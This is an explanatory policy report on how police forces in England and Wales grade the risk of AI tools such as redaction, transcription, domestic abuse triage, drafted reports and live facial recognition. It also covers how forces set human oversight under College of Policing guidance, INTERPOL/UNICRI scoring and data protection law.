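# Setting the level of human oversight and quality assurance for each AI tool in policing

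## What a force has to decide for each AI tool

Police forces in England and Wales use artificial intelligence (AI) to black out personal details in documents, transcribe interviews, sort cases by risk, draft text and look for wanted people in crowds. An AI tool here means software that infers its outputs from data. Each of the 43 territorial forces largely chooses its own tools. The College of Policing, the professional body for the police, expects every force to have a written policy that covers each tool individually.

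The College of Policing, in the *Ongoing monitoring* page of its AI guidance (2025), expects a force's policy to set the level of human oversight for each tool (who looks at the output, and when) and the quality assurance (how the force finds out whether the tool works well enough). The policy also has to set out what the force will do if the tool fails and how staff who use it can raise concerns.

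The College covers all this in one sentence, and a force has to look elsewhere for much of the detail. For quality assurance, the College refers forces to sections B and C of a separate checklist. It asks for contingency plans in case the tool fails, and a map of the other systems that would be affected if it stopped. Essex Police has already paused its live facial recognition cameras over possible accuracy and bias risks, as the data protection regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), reported in *Why data protection lies at the heart of responsible police use* (2026). The College also asks for a process for escalating concerns from inside and outside the force. It gives the least guidance on human oversight. Its page has no scale of oversight levels and no rule for choosing between them, only a reminder that people, not the AI, make the decisions.

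This is guidance, not statute. The College of Policing first published it on 17 June 2025 for the people who run AI projects inside forces. The overview, *Building AI-enabled tools and systems* (College of Policing, 2025), states that it creates no new obligations. That is slightly at odds with the wording of the requirement, which is that force policy "will also need to" cover the four parts. The College probably sees the four parts as a way to meet duties that forces already have. Some of those duties are statutory, chiefly under the Data Protection Act 2018 and the Equality Act 2010. Others come from two sets of authorised professional practice (APP), the College's standards for policing, on data ethics and on data-driven technologies. The College consulted the public on both in 2024, as it announced in *AI guidance and Authorised Professional Practice (APP) on Data Ethics*.

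The civil liberties group Statewatch points out in *England and Wales* that no statute deals specifically with police use of AI. So a force that left one of the four parts blank would not break a law by that alone, but it would find it harder to show that it had met its existing legal duties.

### Who decides and who answers

The chief constable authorises the purchase of a tool and its use in the force, and has to be satisfied that it is effective and safe. The Home Office likewise says in its factsheet *Police use of artificial intelligence (AI)* (2026) that chief officers decide when and how to use AI, and that they answer to the police and crime commissioner (PCC), the elected official who oversees the force, until the government abolishes and replaces that post.

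The College of Policing's *Appendix 2* (2025) lists suggested roles beneath the chief constable. An AI lead watches for new products and maintains the force's central register of AI tools, if the force keeps one. A project lead runs the scoping and testing of a particular tool and sets the requirements for monitoring it. The project lead then hands over to a product manager, who oversees the monitoring in daily use and provides the contingency plans. A tool needs authorisation from the head of information security before it goes live.

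In that list, two of the four parts of the policy have owners: quality assurance and contingencies. Nobody has the job of running the route for staff concerns. Nobody is explicitly named to set the level of human oversight either, though the project lead, who "designs governance arrangements", is presumably responsible for it. A force has to assign both tasks itself.

The chief constable decides after taking advice from people outside the project. Where an assessment shows a high risk to people's rights, the College of Policing's *Governance* (2025) strongly encourages review by an independently chaired ethics committee, which the PCC's office convenes. A lower-risk tool can go to a lighter forum if it is separate from the project's own board. Neither body can block a tool, but the College wants forces to record the advice and how it affected the decision, so that an auditor can later see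 whether the chief constable overrode it. Individual officers also share responsibility. A policy does not release them from the law or policing's Code of Ethics, and they have to judge for themselves when to depart from a tool's recommendations.

A force can make these decisions only if somebody senior knows the tool is in use. Between March 2023 and September 2024, Metropolitan Police officers and staff used Auror, a platform on which retailers share reports of shoplifting, and which uses techniques including AI and facial recognition. The force had never formally approved it. According to ITPro's *ICO reprimands Metropolitan Police over use of shadow IT*, staff created around 500 accounts, and in nine months of 2024 they uploaded personal information about 179 people, three of them under 18. Nobody had carried out a data protection impact assessment, the standard analysis of the risks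 a system poses to the people whose data it handles. The College's guidance has no penalties of its own, but the ICO reprimanded the force under data protection law.

The Auror case is extreme, but senior control can be weak over approved software too. Local Government Lawyer reports in *Police forces must make sure there is clear senior oversight* that the ICO audited five forces on facial recognition and made 107 recommendations, all of which the forces accepted at least in part. The ICO called for clear senior oversight of the staff who use the technology. Statewatch quotes William Webster, the official who oversees police use of biometrics and surveillance technology, as saying that forces are acquiring powerful technologies "without fully understanding the capabilities". If he is right, some chief constables are accountable for tools they do not understand well enough to assess.

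### The Covenant, the Playbook, the checklist and PoliceAI

The National Police Chiefs' Council (NPCC), through which chief officers agree common positions, has produced a set of principles and two working documents that can help forces make these decisions. All NPCC members endorsed the principles, called the *Covenant for Using Artificial Intelligence (AI) in Policing*, on 28 September 2023, and everyone who develops or uses AI in policing must give them "due regard". According to UKAuthority's *Police adviser publishes principles for use of AI*, AI should be lawful, transparent, explainable, responsible, accountable and robust, and chief constables and PCCs are responsible for upholding the principles. The principles are too broad to settle how many transcripts a sergeant should check, but they carry more weight because the College built them into its data ethics APP.

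The NPCC's AI Playbook is a practical guide to adopting AI, including who should do what when a force deploys a tool. The NPCC also produced the more detailed Responsible AI checklist with PROBabLE Futures, a research project led by Northumbria University. The College of Policing's *Selecting and working with suppliers* (2025) recommends that forces use the checklist to assess products before buying them. It combines technical, operational, legal and ethical questions with case studies that classify particular features or test results as red, orange or green flags. *Beyond Responsible AI*, from the Society of Evidence Based Policing, says the checklist is part of procurement guidance and increasingly a condition of funding. It also says policing still has no systematic way to learn whether a tool improves what it was bought to improve. For example, a transcription tool could meet every accuracy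 requirement without saving staff time.

The College describes the checklist as a living document. But the checklist, the Playbook and the College's guidance all appear unchanged since July 2026, so the 2025 texts are still the ones to use.

The newest national body is PoliceAI, which launched on 10 June 2026. It grew out of the NPCC's AI team, the College hosts it, and it has about 50 staff and £75 million of Home Office funding over three years, according to the NPCC's *New AI centre to free up frontline time, speed up justice* (2026). It is to test and compare products for all 43 forces and publish a register of the tools they use. That should spare a small force from evaluating a language model by itself. But the Home Office's *Police use of artificial intelligence (AI)* rules out any role for PoliceAI in judging whether a use is ethical or in acting on a tool's output, and chief officers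 remain responsible for both.

### Why one rule cannot cover every tool

The fullest count of the tools comes from PROBabLE Futures, whose interactive map covers 70. The project's paper, *The Use of Probabilistic AI in Law Enforcement* (Lawal, Kotsoglou and colleagues, 2026), drew on interviews with police, prosecutors, barristers, officials and technology companies. Northumbria University reports that 27 of the mapped tools are live and around 34 are on trial, and that 52% come from commercial vendors. Statewatch counts only 27 as trialled and lists more than a dozen others as experiments or as uses of unknown status, so the number on trial depends on how a trial is defined.

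The total covers the whole criminal justice system, including prisons and probation, so not all 70 are police tools. It is also probably too low. In an interim report on the same project, *Mapping the Probabilistic AI Ecosystem in Criminal Justice in England and Wales*, Taka, Sevegnani and colleagues (2025) acknowledged that many forces were unrepresented because some of the people they approached refused, withdrew or never replied. At that stage the researchers had interviewed nine police officers from seven forces.

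Statewatch counts 41 tools that analyse material (matching a face, transcribing a recording), 19 that combine data to predict or profile, and 28 that generate new content such as a summary. These figures add up to 88, more than the number of tools, because some tools do more than one of these things. Five kinds of tool show how differently the tools can go wrong.

Redaction software removes sensitive details from long documents before they leave the force. The College of Policing's *Deciding when to use AI* (2025) suggests it as a starting point for forces with little experience of AI. Most of the software's mistakes are minor, such as blacking out a street name that could have stayed. But an occasional mistake is serious, such as leaving a victim's new address readable in papers that go to the defence.

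Interview transcription can change what a witness appears to have said. The recording survives, so a passage is easy to check if someone suspects an error. The transcript may also go straight into other software. Taka and colleagues describe chains in which one tool transcribes and the next summarises or translates. A word that the first tool transcribed wrongly then appears in a summary without the audio to check it against.

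Domestic abuse triage tools, which rank reports so that officers can reach the most dangerous situations first, are harder to oversee. The trade body techUK lists domestic abuse risk assessment tools with redaction and live facial recognition as examples of AI's benefits, but their errors have little in common. An officer who reads "medium risk" has no recording to check it against. If the score is wrong, the force may not find out until someone is injured weeks later.

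AI-drafted reports are most familiar from the United States. Police1's *AI in Policing* describes how the software writes an account of an incident from the audio of an officer's body-worn camera, and the officer then reviews, edits and signs it. The draft reads smoothly even when it is wrong. Evdoxia Taka of the PROBabLE Futures team told Statewatch that generative tools could inadvertently add content to a witness statement, making a weak case look stronger and leading to a charge that should never have been brought.

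Live facial recognition compares the faces of passers-by with a watchlist and alerts officers to possible matches. By March 2026, 13 of the 43 forces used it, according to POST, Parliament's science and technology research office. A mistaken match can lead an officer to approach a member of the public within minutes. The College of Policing classes this use as high risk and wants forces to take expert legal advice on it.

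One rule would not suit all five tools. Requiring an officer to examine every output before anyone acts on it is sensible for a face match, but for redaction it would mean rereading every page, which would use up some of the time the software is meant to save. The Home Office estimates that audio-visual redaction tools and better processes could save the equivalent of 550 full-time staff a year if every force adopted them. A rule relaxed enough to protect that saving would be reckless for domestic abuse triage.

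A single product can need more than one rule. In August 2026 the College of Policing released a ten-minute course on Microsoft Copilot, a general-purpose assistant that forces can get through their national Microsoft 365 agreement. Under the College's *National training for responsible use of generative AI* (2026), staff may use Copilot for administrative work if they check its output and stay accountable for it. They need specific approval to use it to create, edit or review material for the evidential process. These different rules for the same software are a good reason to set policy by use and not by product name.

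### Kinds of check and kinds of error

A *human in the loop* is a person who must review an output before anyone acts on it. The government's *Police use of facial recognition* explains that after a live facial recognition alert, an officer on the street decides what to do and needs reasonable grounds before making an arrest. The College of Policing adds that the person must make the decision "aware of its risks and limitations", but the PROBabLE Futures researchers found that this condition is often not met in practice. The officer sees only the alerts. When the system finds no match, it deletes the face data immediately, and nobody reviews that result.

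With a *human on the loop*, the tool acts by itself while a person watches and can step in. For example, software might route calls to 101, the non-emergency number, while a control-room supervisor watches the queue and takes back any call that looks urgent. *Sampled review* is lighter still, with staff checking a chosen fraction of the outputs, usually after use. A disclosure officer who rechecks 50 of the month's 1,000 redacted files will probably miss any error in the other 950.

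*Quality assurance* is the planned testing, sampling and auditing that shows whether the tool and its reviewers perform as they should. For interview transcription, a force could run the software on old recordings for which it already has careful transcripts, count the mistakes, and repeat the test every few months. The College of Policing wants forces to test every machine-learning tool on their own data, however much it has been tested elsewhere. Oversight and quality assurance are easy to confuse because the same person may do both. An officer who corrects an error in a transcript is exercising oversight, but the force learns how often such errors occur only if somebody records and counts the corrections.

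The errors come in two kinds. A *false positive* is a wrong alert. In a pilot in Croydon, south London, the Metropolitan Police scanned almost half a million faces and reported "just one false alert", though it has not released the full evaluation, as Statewatch noted in *England*. A *false negative* is a case that should have raised an alert but did not, such as a domestic abuse report that a triage tool grades as low risk shortly before a serious assault. The Croydon figure covers only false positives. To estimate how many people on the watchlist walked past the cameras unnoticed, a force would have to run a separate test, for example by adding volunteers to a watchlist and sending them through the crowd.

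## How the risk of a tool is graded

A police force that sets its AI policy by use usually gives each use a *risk tier*, such as low or high, based on how much harm the use could do and how likely that harm is. The tier then guides how closely people check the output.

The College of Policing's *Scoping, risk and commissioning* suggests, but does not require, that a force score its risks and then set thresholds for those it will accept, monitor, report, refer to outside experts or avoid. Each force sets its own thresholds, so one could accept a use that its neighbour rejects. For the scoring, the College recommends a risk assessment designed by INTERPOL, the international police organisation, and UNICRI, the United Nations' crime and justice research institute. The assessment is part of a toolkit that the two bodies published in June 2023 with EU funding (INTERPOL, *Artificial Intelligence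 Toolkit*).

### From a description to a tier

Grading starts with a description of the use. "Turns recordings of suspect interviews into text for the case file" is a better description than "transcription", which is too vague to grade, because it shows whose words the software handles and where the text goes next. INTERPOL and UNICRI's *Risk Assessment Questionnaire* (2024) has nine preparatory questions for this stage, on matters such as how people might misuse the tool and how it could affect human rights. The two organizations recommend that lawyers help answer them.

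The force then lists who could be harmed, and how. A bad interview transcript could most obviously harm the suspect, but it also harms the victim if the case collapses because of it. The College wants forces to map the groups that a tool may affect disproportionately. It also wants the information security team to lead a risk assessment, for which the Police Digital Service's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Assessment v1.0* (2025) provides a template. That template covers security risks, and a transcription tool could pass it and still get a suspect's words wrong, so a force needs to assess harm to people as well.

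The project team then completes a questionnaire with 24 pairs of questions: one pair on lawfulness, six on minimising harm, eight on human autonomy and nine on fairness. In each pair, the team scores how likely a particular problem is to hurt people and how serious the harm would be, each on a scale from 1 to 5.

| Score | Likelihood | Impact |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Very unlikely: only in exceptional circumstances | Insignificant: slight inconvenience at most |
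| 2 | Unlikely: outside the normal course of events | Limited: contained damage, nothing long-term |
| 3 | Possible: happens occasionally | Moderate: significant harm, fairly simple recovery |
| 4 | Likely: happens frequently | Severe: serious harm, difficult or costly recovery |
| 5 | Very likely: almost certain | Catastrophic: devastating harm, perhaps beyond recovery |

The team multiplies the two scores. A result of 1 to 3 is Low, 4 to 6 is Medium, 8 to 12 is High and 15 to 25 is Extreme. High risks need immediate attention and strong mitigation. For Extreme risks, the options include redesigning or abandoning the system.

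Most of the questions are about the likelihood of harm, but it is easy to score the likelihood of error instead, which is usually much higher. For example, transcription software probably gets something wrong in most recordings, but few of those mistakes hurt anyone.

The team now has 24 scores, but the questionnaire has no rule for turning them into one tier. Averaging would be a bad choice because the questions extend to matters such as energy use and running costs, and low scores there can offset a high score for a serious harm. A tool that scored 20 for wrongful arrest and 2 for everything else would average 2.75, which is Low. Taking the highest score is safer and shows which harm put the tool in its tier.

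Finally, the force records who accepted the risk. The questionnaire has a column for the *risk owner*, the person or team with the authority to respond to each risk, who should receive the reasoning along with the number. In England and Wales, the chief constable still decides whether to deploy the tool. A tool's tier can also determine who else reviews it. Under the York Regional Police Service Board's *Artificial Intelligence Technology Policy* (2026) in Ontario, the board, which oversees the force, takes part in reviewing AI that has a moderate to high risk of disproportionately affecting some members of the community.

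### What raises a tier

Two teams could answer the same 24 questions and reach different tiers unless they agree on what makes a use dangerous. The fullest treatment of that comes from RAND, an American research organisation. Warren, Ballard and Anderson (2026), in *An AI Taxonomy for Criminal Justice*, classified AI tools for the Council on Criminal Justice, a US think tank. They grouped the tools by function:

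- risk assessment and prediction
- surveillance, monitoring and identification
- analysis and decision support
- operations and case management
- training, treatment and services

Every tool has a High, Medium or Low tag for "equity risk", the likelihood that it will treat some demographic groups worse than others. Equity risk is narrower than a tool's overall danger, and the tags are based on how tools typically work, not on measured outcomes. But the reasons behind the tags are useful for grading risk in general. The tags take 12 features into account and depend mainly on five: what is at stake, when in the process the output arrives, how heavily later decisions rely on it, how easily someone can spot an error, and whether the people affected can challenge it. There is no formula for combining the features, and one can offset another. For example, DNA matching can decide a trial, but its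 tag is only Medium, partly because courts have formal ways to review it.

A tool's effect on people's liberty raises its risk tier more than any other factor. Facial recognition is rated High, and Warren and colleagues cite at least seven confirmed misidentifications in the United States, six of them involving Black people.

The grade also depends on how close a tool is to the decision. Tools that predict whether a person will reoffend or turn violent officially inform a human decision, but they are tagged High because in practice their scores often shape what the human decides. Fingerprint matching is tagged Medium partly because it produces an early lead that people can review.

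Reversibility is already part of the impact scale, where the main difference between a 3 and a 4 is how hard it is to recover. Staff can restore a wrongly deleted street name in a minute, but if a victim's address leaks, nobody can take it back, and the victim may have to move again. Some errors also leave no time to correct them. In Baltimore County in October 2025, gun-detection software mistook a student's bag of Doritos for a weapon, and armed police responded.

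The effect of a tool's scale on its risk is less straightforward. The College warns that AI can spread harm further and less visibly than older methods, which is a reason to grade widely used tools more strictly. Warren and colleagues caution that wide reach does not always mean greater risk, since a system that affects a whole population may attract more scrutiny. This is probably true of camera vans in a high street, but less so of software that plans patrols, which has a High tag partly because its errors are hard to isolate without comparing neighbourhoods.

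A use that involves vulnerable people should also be graded as higher risk. INTERPOL and UNICRI include separate questions on whether the force has engaged with vulnerable groups, whether the tool affects them disproportionately, and whether it works for people of different ages and abilities. For example, research that Warren and colleagues cite found that speech recognition had unequal error rates across dialects, accents and demographic groups, so a tool that works well for most callers may work badly for those who most need the police to understand them.

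A tool can become much riskier when its output is used as evidence. Gunshot detection, which uses microphones to locate suspected shots, is tagged Low to Medium on the grounds that people can detect its errors after the incident. A false alert that only sends a patrol car to an empty street wastes a few minutes. But in *Williams v. City of Chicago*, a federal civil rights lawsuit, an alert from one such system had contributed to a wrongful arrest and nearly a year in jail before trial. For tools that may affect investigations or evidence, the College tells forces to work closely with the Crown Prosecution Service and to follow a joint procedure it has agreed with the NPCC.

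A tool's tier should also rise when its output feeds another tool, because errors can accumulate along the chain. This seems to be part of the reason translation is tagged Medium and transcription Low. According to the paper, translation errors "may cascade before verification". Errors in a transcript can do the same if it goes straight into a summariser.

### Grades for the five tools

The scores below are illustrative and do not come from any police force. Each row covers one serious but realistic harm. Likelihood is the chance of that harm occurring in a single file, interview, report or alert, before the force adds any human check. The last column shows the nearest equity tag for comparison.

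| Use | Harm scored | Likelihood | Impact | Score and tier (illustrative) | Nearest tag from Warren and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Redacting case papers for the defence | A victim's new address stays readable | 1 | 4 | 4, Medium | Low (document review) |
| Transcribing a suspect interview | A missing word turns a denial into an admission | 2 | 4 | 8, High | Low (transcription) |
| Ranking domestic abuse reports | A victim in danger gets a low rank and no visit | 2 | 5 | 10, High | High (violence risk assessment) |
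| Drafting an officer's report of an arrest | An invented detail supports a charge | 3 | 4 | 12, High | Medium (report generation) |
| Live facial recognition | Police arrest the wrong person | 2 | 4 | 8, High | High (facial recognition) |

The drafted report scores highest, above live facial recognition, because text-generating software can add things nobody said. Warren and colleagues mention a test in Heber City, Utah, where the software wrote in a draft report that an officer had turned into a frog, because it had picked up *The Princess and the Frog* from a television in the background. Any officer would catch that, but an invented detail that is plausible, such as a suspect reaching for a pocket, is much easier to miss.

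Four of the five uses are rated High, but for different reasons. An officer can check a transcript against the recording but has nothing similar to check a domestic abuse ranking against. A force therefore needs to record the harm and both scores alongside the tier, because "High" alone is not enough to choose the right check.

The table also shows a problem with the INTERPOL and UNICRI method. They say that a force should accept only Low risks and should reduce all others until they are Low. But a severe impact scores 4, so even the lowest likelihood gives 4 × 1 = 4, which is Medium. A force therefore can't get the risk down to Low just by making a severe harm rarer, and would have to make the harm itself less serious. For facial recognition, it could forbid officers to detain anyone because of an alert alone, so that the worst result of a false match would usually be a short conversation.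 There may be no equivalent for a domestic abuse ranking. A force that followed the rule literally would have to give up such tools, which is presumably one reason the College lets forces set their own thresholds.

### The same transcription tool in two tiers

Suppose a force buys one transcription product and uses it for two jobs. The first is taking minutes at an internal meeting about vehicle maintenance. The software drops a word, so "we did not approve the overtime" becomes "we did approve the overtime". An attendee notices and corrects it. Harm is possible (3), because a colleague may act on the minutes before they are corrected, but it is insignificant (1), so the risk score is 3 × 1 = 3, which is Low.

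In the second job, the software transcribes an interview with a suspect, and "I did not hit him" becomes "I did hit him". The mistake is the same, but the text now concerns someone's liberty. It may become evidence, and a second tool may summarise it for a prosecutor who never hears the recording. The suspect may also have an accent that the software handles badly. Even if such a mistake is unlikely in any one interview (2), its impact is severe (4), so the risk score is 2 × 4 = 8, which is High.

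Both North American schemes class transcription as low risk. Warren and colleagues tag it Low for police, courts and prisons. The Toronto Police Services Board's *Use of New Artificial Intelligence Technology Policy*, a draft for public consultation, gave the transcription of body-worn camera recordings as an example of low risk. Those recordings can include an arrest or a victim's first account, so the Low rating is right only if people check the recording before they rely on the transcript. Warren and colleagues partly allow for this, because their tags assume standard use with human oversight and they accept that other deployments may need further review.

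Internal minutes can also be high-risk. The minutes of a meeting about a child at risk may determine what several agencies do next, and leaving out the word "not" could be as serious there as in the record of a suspect interview.

### Whether the numbers are too precise

The scores are ordinal, so they rank harms but do not measure how much worse one is than another. Multiplying the scores counts a severe harm (4) as twice as bad as a limited one (2), which is not necessarily true.

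This can change which risk looks worse. A risk that is very likely but limited scores 10 (5 × 2), while one that is unlikely but severe scores 8 (2 × 4), so the first ranks higher. If the five levels of impact were numbered 1, 2, 4, 8 and 16 instead, they would stay in the same order, and the wider gaps would arguably suit the definitions better. The first risk would still score 10, but the second would score 16 (2 × 8) and rank higher, even though nobody has learned anything new about either risk.

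Multiplication also gives very different risks the same score. A trivial problem that is almost certain (5 × 1) and a catastrophe that is very unlikely (1 × 5) both score 5 and count as Medium. The catastrophe could also count as Extreme, because the written description of that tier covers any risk whose impact would be "catastrophic".

Small judgements can have large effects on a tool's grade. Reasonable people could disagree about whether a dangerous misranking by the domestic abuse tool is "unlikely" or "possible". If the grading team chose "possible" instead of "unlikely", the score would rise from 10 to 15, and a tool that needed robust mitigation would become a candidate for withdrawal.

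The risk score also depends on the period or unit used to judge likelihood, which INTERPOL and UNICRI do not specify. Suppose that redaction software leaves a dangerous address readable in one file in 10,000, and that a force redacts 12,000 files a year. The harm is very unlikely in any one file, which gives the Medium score of 4 in the table. But the chance of at least one such leak during the year is about 70%, so scoring by the year raises the likelihood to 4 and the result to 16, which makes the same software Extreme.

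These faults are serious. A force should not use the scores to rank its tools, and a score of 12 against 8 does not mean the drafted report is 50% riskier than the transcript. But the faults come mostly from multiplying likelihood by impact, and a force could grade its tools without doing that. Grading without numbers can also be inconsistent. Warren and colleagues use no numbers, and they rate software for analysing electronic tags Medium in one appendix and High in another. With separate scores for likelihood and impact, someone who disagrees with a tier can at least see which of the two is in dispute.

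Some of these problems are easy to fix. A force can state what its likelihood score refers to, and look at the likelihood and impact scores before looking at their product. It can also rate any use with a catastrophic impact as at least High, however unlikely the harm. Extending this rule to severe impacts would move redaction into High as well, and the extra checking might not be worthwhile.

### Grading the technology or the use

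Some policies assign one risk tier to a whole technology instead of scoring each tool. According to the record on openparliament.ca, an official of the Toronto board told a Canadian parliamentary committee that anything using facial recognition or other biometrics counts as high risk. The official said such tools need considerable review before adoption and at least two years of follow-up. A force could make similar rules for all large language models (LLMs), the AI models that produce text, or for all chatbots.

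The objection is that harm depends on what people do with a technology. Toronto's biometric rule would cover an iris scanner that checks identities at a secure door, though Warren and colleagues tag iris scanning as Low. A rule for chatbots could instead rate the risk too low. A chatbot that tells people when the police station opens can do little damage, and the College suggests answering online enquiries as a suitable early use of AI. But if someone who is being stalked asks the same chatbot for help and receives the opening hours, the consequences could be terrible.

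The Toronto board said in its consultation that risk depends both on how a technology was developed and on how the police will use it. One of its examples of high risk was a system that recommends where to deploy units to suppress as much crime as possible. It rated a system that analyses traffic and recommends where to deploy officers as medium risk. Software recommends where officers go in both cases, but the officers are sent to do different things. The EU's list of high-risk systems is also organised largely by use.

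Still, grading by technology is quick and hard to evade. Grading by use relies on an honest description of the use, and a project team that wants its tool approved has an incentive to understate it. The technology also affects how likely an error is, since an LLM can invent text whether it is writing minutes or a witness statement.

Use-based criteria can also be vague. The Canadian advocacy group PIAC complained that the criteria in Toronto's draft policy were imprecise and that some were placed too low on the risk scale. The Toronto Police Services Board approved the policy in February 2022 and amended it in January 2024 (*Use of Artificial Intelligence Technology*, 2022).

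On balance the objection is right, and a tool's use should decide its tier. But a force can still require a minimum level of review for certain technologies. For instance, someone outside the project could review every biometric tool, even if they then agree that the door scanner is low risk.

### When to reopen a tier

A tier applies to the use that the force described, so it no longer applies when that use changes. The Toronto police board's policy covers new AI and "previously approved AI technology that will be used for novel purposes or circumstances", according to the Toronto Police Service's *Artificial Intelligence*. INTERPOL and UNICRI recommend repeating their questionnaire periodically, and whenever the technical components, the operating environment or the people involved change.

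Changes that involve no purchase are the most likely to escape notice. A sergeant may try the minutes software on a witness interview, an administrator may connect the transcripts to a summariser, or detectives may gradually stop listening to the recordings. In each case the product and contract stay the same, so nothing prompts the procurement team to look again. A force could guard against this by listing each tool's permitted uses in its AI register and requiring a new grade for any other use. The product manager, who already oversees monitoring, would be a sensible person to enforce this.

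A tool can also move to a lower tier. INTERPOL and UNICRI want the force to score the risk again after adding safeguards, and they acknowledge that safeguards sometimes fail to reduce a risk as intended. A force that adds a human check to its interview transcripts should therefore keep them in the High tier until it has evidence that the checkers catch the errors.

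## What the law requires of the human decision

Where an AI output could seriously harm someone, the law sets a minimum that a force must meet whatever risk tier it has given the tool. In England and Wales that minimum comes mainly from the Data Protection Act 2018, which restricts decisions in which no person has played a real part, and the Equality Act 2010, which requires a force to look into whether a tool may discriminate. The European Union's AI Act goes into more detail about what the person checking an output must be able to do, though it does not bind British forces.

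### Which decisions the rules cover

Part 3 of the Data Protection Act governs personal data that the police use for law enforcement. The UK GDPR, the general data protection regime, covers the rest of a force's data, such as its staff records.

Under the old section 49, as it stood in *Part 3 Law enforcement processing* (2018), a force could not take a significant decision "based solely on automated processing" unless a law required or authorised it. The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 replaced that rule with sections 50A to 50D of the *Data Protection Act 2018*, which have been fully in force since 5 February 2026. The law now does not generally require a human decision. For most significant decisions, a force may either keep a person genuinely involved or leave the decision to software and give the people affected certain rights as safeguards.

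A decision is significant if it has an adverse legal effect, or a similarly serious adverse effect, on the person whose data the force is using. A charge clearly qualifies. The police rule is slightly narrower than the UK GDPR rule, which doesn't require the effect to be adverse.

The meaning of "decision" is less obvious. The ICO's *What does the UK GDPR say about ADM?* (2026), a draft guide to automated decision-making, defines it broadly as a conclusion, reached after some analysis, that may influence what happens to a person or engage their rights. Software that only applies a rule someone set in advance is not making a decision of its own.

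On that reading, redaction and transcription software usually fall outside the rules, because blacking out a phone number or typing up an interview does not reach a conclusion about anyone. A domestic abuse triage tool is different because it evaluates people and its ranking influences whether the police visit. The victim could suffer the adverse effect if the tool ranks her too low and the police do not visit.

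### What counts as meaningful involvement

Under section 50A, a decision is solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement in the taking of the decision". The Act does not define "meaningful" and requires only that a force consider, among other things, how far the decision rests on profiling (using software to evaluate things like a person's behaviour, reliability or movements). The ICO explains that profiling is often complex, so reviewers find it hard to explain or challenge the result. A reviewer therefore probably has to do more with a risk score than with a number plate match, which anyone can compare with the photograph.

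Ministers can make regulations declaring that a particular arrangement does or does not count as meaningful involvement, if both Houses of Parliament approve. Otherwise the most detailed help is the ICO's draft. It covers the UK GDPR and not Part 3, but the wording of the test is the same in both. In the ICO's view, the reviewer should:

- review the decision at a point where the review can affect the outcome
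- be able to influence that outcome
- have the discretion and authority to change the decision
- have enough training to understand the system's logic, limits and risks
- take into account the data and other factors behind the decision

The reviewer should meet these criteria for every decision about a person, and the organisation should record how the reviewer was involved. The review has to come before anyone applies the decision. Designing the system or entering its data does not count as involvement. In one of the ICO's examples, a manager warns an employee about lateness after the clocking-in system flags it. This counts as involvement because the manager reviews the attendance data before deciding whether to issue the warning.

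The ICO also rejects ad hoc spot checks, because some decisions never get one. If staff review one domestic abuse score in 20, the other 19 decisions are automated on the ICO's reading, however careful the one review was. The same applies when a supervisor watches a queue and steps in occasionally. These lighter checks are fine for redaction, but a force that uses them for a significant decision has to rely on the safeguards.

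The draft has limited authority. In August, the law firm Arnold & Porter noted in *The ICO's New Statutory Duty to Produce an AI Code of Practice* (2026) that it was still not final. The ICO must also write a statutory code on AI and automated decisions, which courts will have to take into account where relevant. *ICO's AI code of practice on the horizon*, by the law firm Reed Smith, found no indication of when a draft of that code would appear.

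The ICO's page for law enforcement, *Right not to be subject to automated decision-making*, is out of date. It is marked as under review and still describes the old ban. It also gives people one month to ask for a review, a limit that is not in the new sections. But its account of human intervention is still useful and, if anything, stricter than the draft. The reviewer must analyse the decision carefully and consider all the available input and output data, "rather than just a token review", and must have the authority and competence to change the result.

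In its *Update to automated decision making guidance* (2026), the ICO said it preferred to update the police guidance along with the general guidance, after consulting selected organisations. Yet the July 2026 version of its work plan for *Law enforcement* guidance lists pages on international transfers and access requests, but none on automated decisions. For now, a force would be sensible to base its policy on the five criteria in the draft. They may change, but a force that meets them is unlikely to fall below any standard that replaces them.

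According to the same out-of-date page, the police rarely make solely automated decisions that harm someone. Whether this is true depends on how strictly one defines "solely automated". The ICO acknowledges that many organisations label their systems "decision support", which keeps them out of the statistics on automated decisions. Reed Smith reports that when the ICO looked at recruitment, it found that many employers who claimed to have human review applied it superficially or inconsistently. Some of their decisions were automated without the applicants knowing. Police work differs from recruitment, but a force has the same incentive to assume that an officer's click amounts to a decision.

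### The safeguards and the way around them

If nobody was meaningfully involved, the force must have measures under section 50C that let the person affected:

- receive information about the decision
- make representations about it
- obtain human intervention
- contest it

A stricter rule applies to sensitive data, which includes information about health, ethnicity and religion, and biometric data that identifies someone. Under section 50B, a force cannot take a significant decision by automated means alone if the decision rests even partly on such data, unless the person has given explicit consent to the use of all the data involved or the law requires or authorises the decision. This rule affects a lot of police work, because facial recognition depends on biometric data and domestic abuse reports often mention injuries or mental health. Suspects are unlikely to consent. A force could argue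 that its general common law powers authorise the decision, but a specific statute would be a much stronger basis.

The police can also set aside the four safeguards where this is needed to avoid prejudicing an investigation. For example, a force need not tell a suspect that software selected him for investigation if telling him would give him time to destroy evidence. Other permitted reasons include protecting public security, national security and the rights of other people. The force must then reconsider the decision as soon as reasonably practicable, with meaningful human involvement. The ICO's *The Data Use and Access Act 2025 (DUAA)* (2025) calls this reconsideration a new safeguard.

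Having a person reconsider the decision afterwards is a weaker safeguard than it looks, because the harm may already be done. If officers have already searched the suspect's home, even a careful review cannot undo the search. The suspect also may not know that software selected him, in which case he can't complain if the reconsideration was a formality. In practice, the force's own records may be the only way to find out whether it was. The exemption also doesn't change the rule on sensitive data, so a force that has no legal basis under section 50B for an automated decision can't make the decision lawful by reconsidering it later.

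### Bridges and the officer who checks the match

Under data protection law, the question is whether a person took part in the decision. That person may still fail to correct the tool's faults, a problem the Court of Appeal dealt with in *R (Bridges) v Chief Constable of South Wales Police* in August 2020.

Ed Bridges, a civil liberties campaigner, challenged South Wales Police over its use of live facial recognition in Cardiff in 2017 and 2018. The court held that the force had acted unlawfully because its policies left individual officers too much discretion over whom to put on a watchlist and where to use the cameras, and that its data protection impact assessment was deficient as a result. The court did not ban the technology, and it rejected the argument that the force's use had been disproportionate.

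The force also lost on the public sector equality duty, under section 149 of the Equality Act, which obliges public bodies to have due regard to the need to eliminate discrimination. It failed in this duty because it had never properly tried to find out, either by itself or through independent testing, whether the software was biased. Nobody had shown that it was. The manufacturer would not disclose its training data, for commercial reasons. The judges thought this understandable, but the force still had to meet its own duty. The force's own figures were no substitute for testing, because the system deleted unmatched faces and the force therefore could not tell whether the cameras flagged some groups disproportionately.

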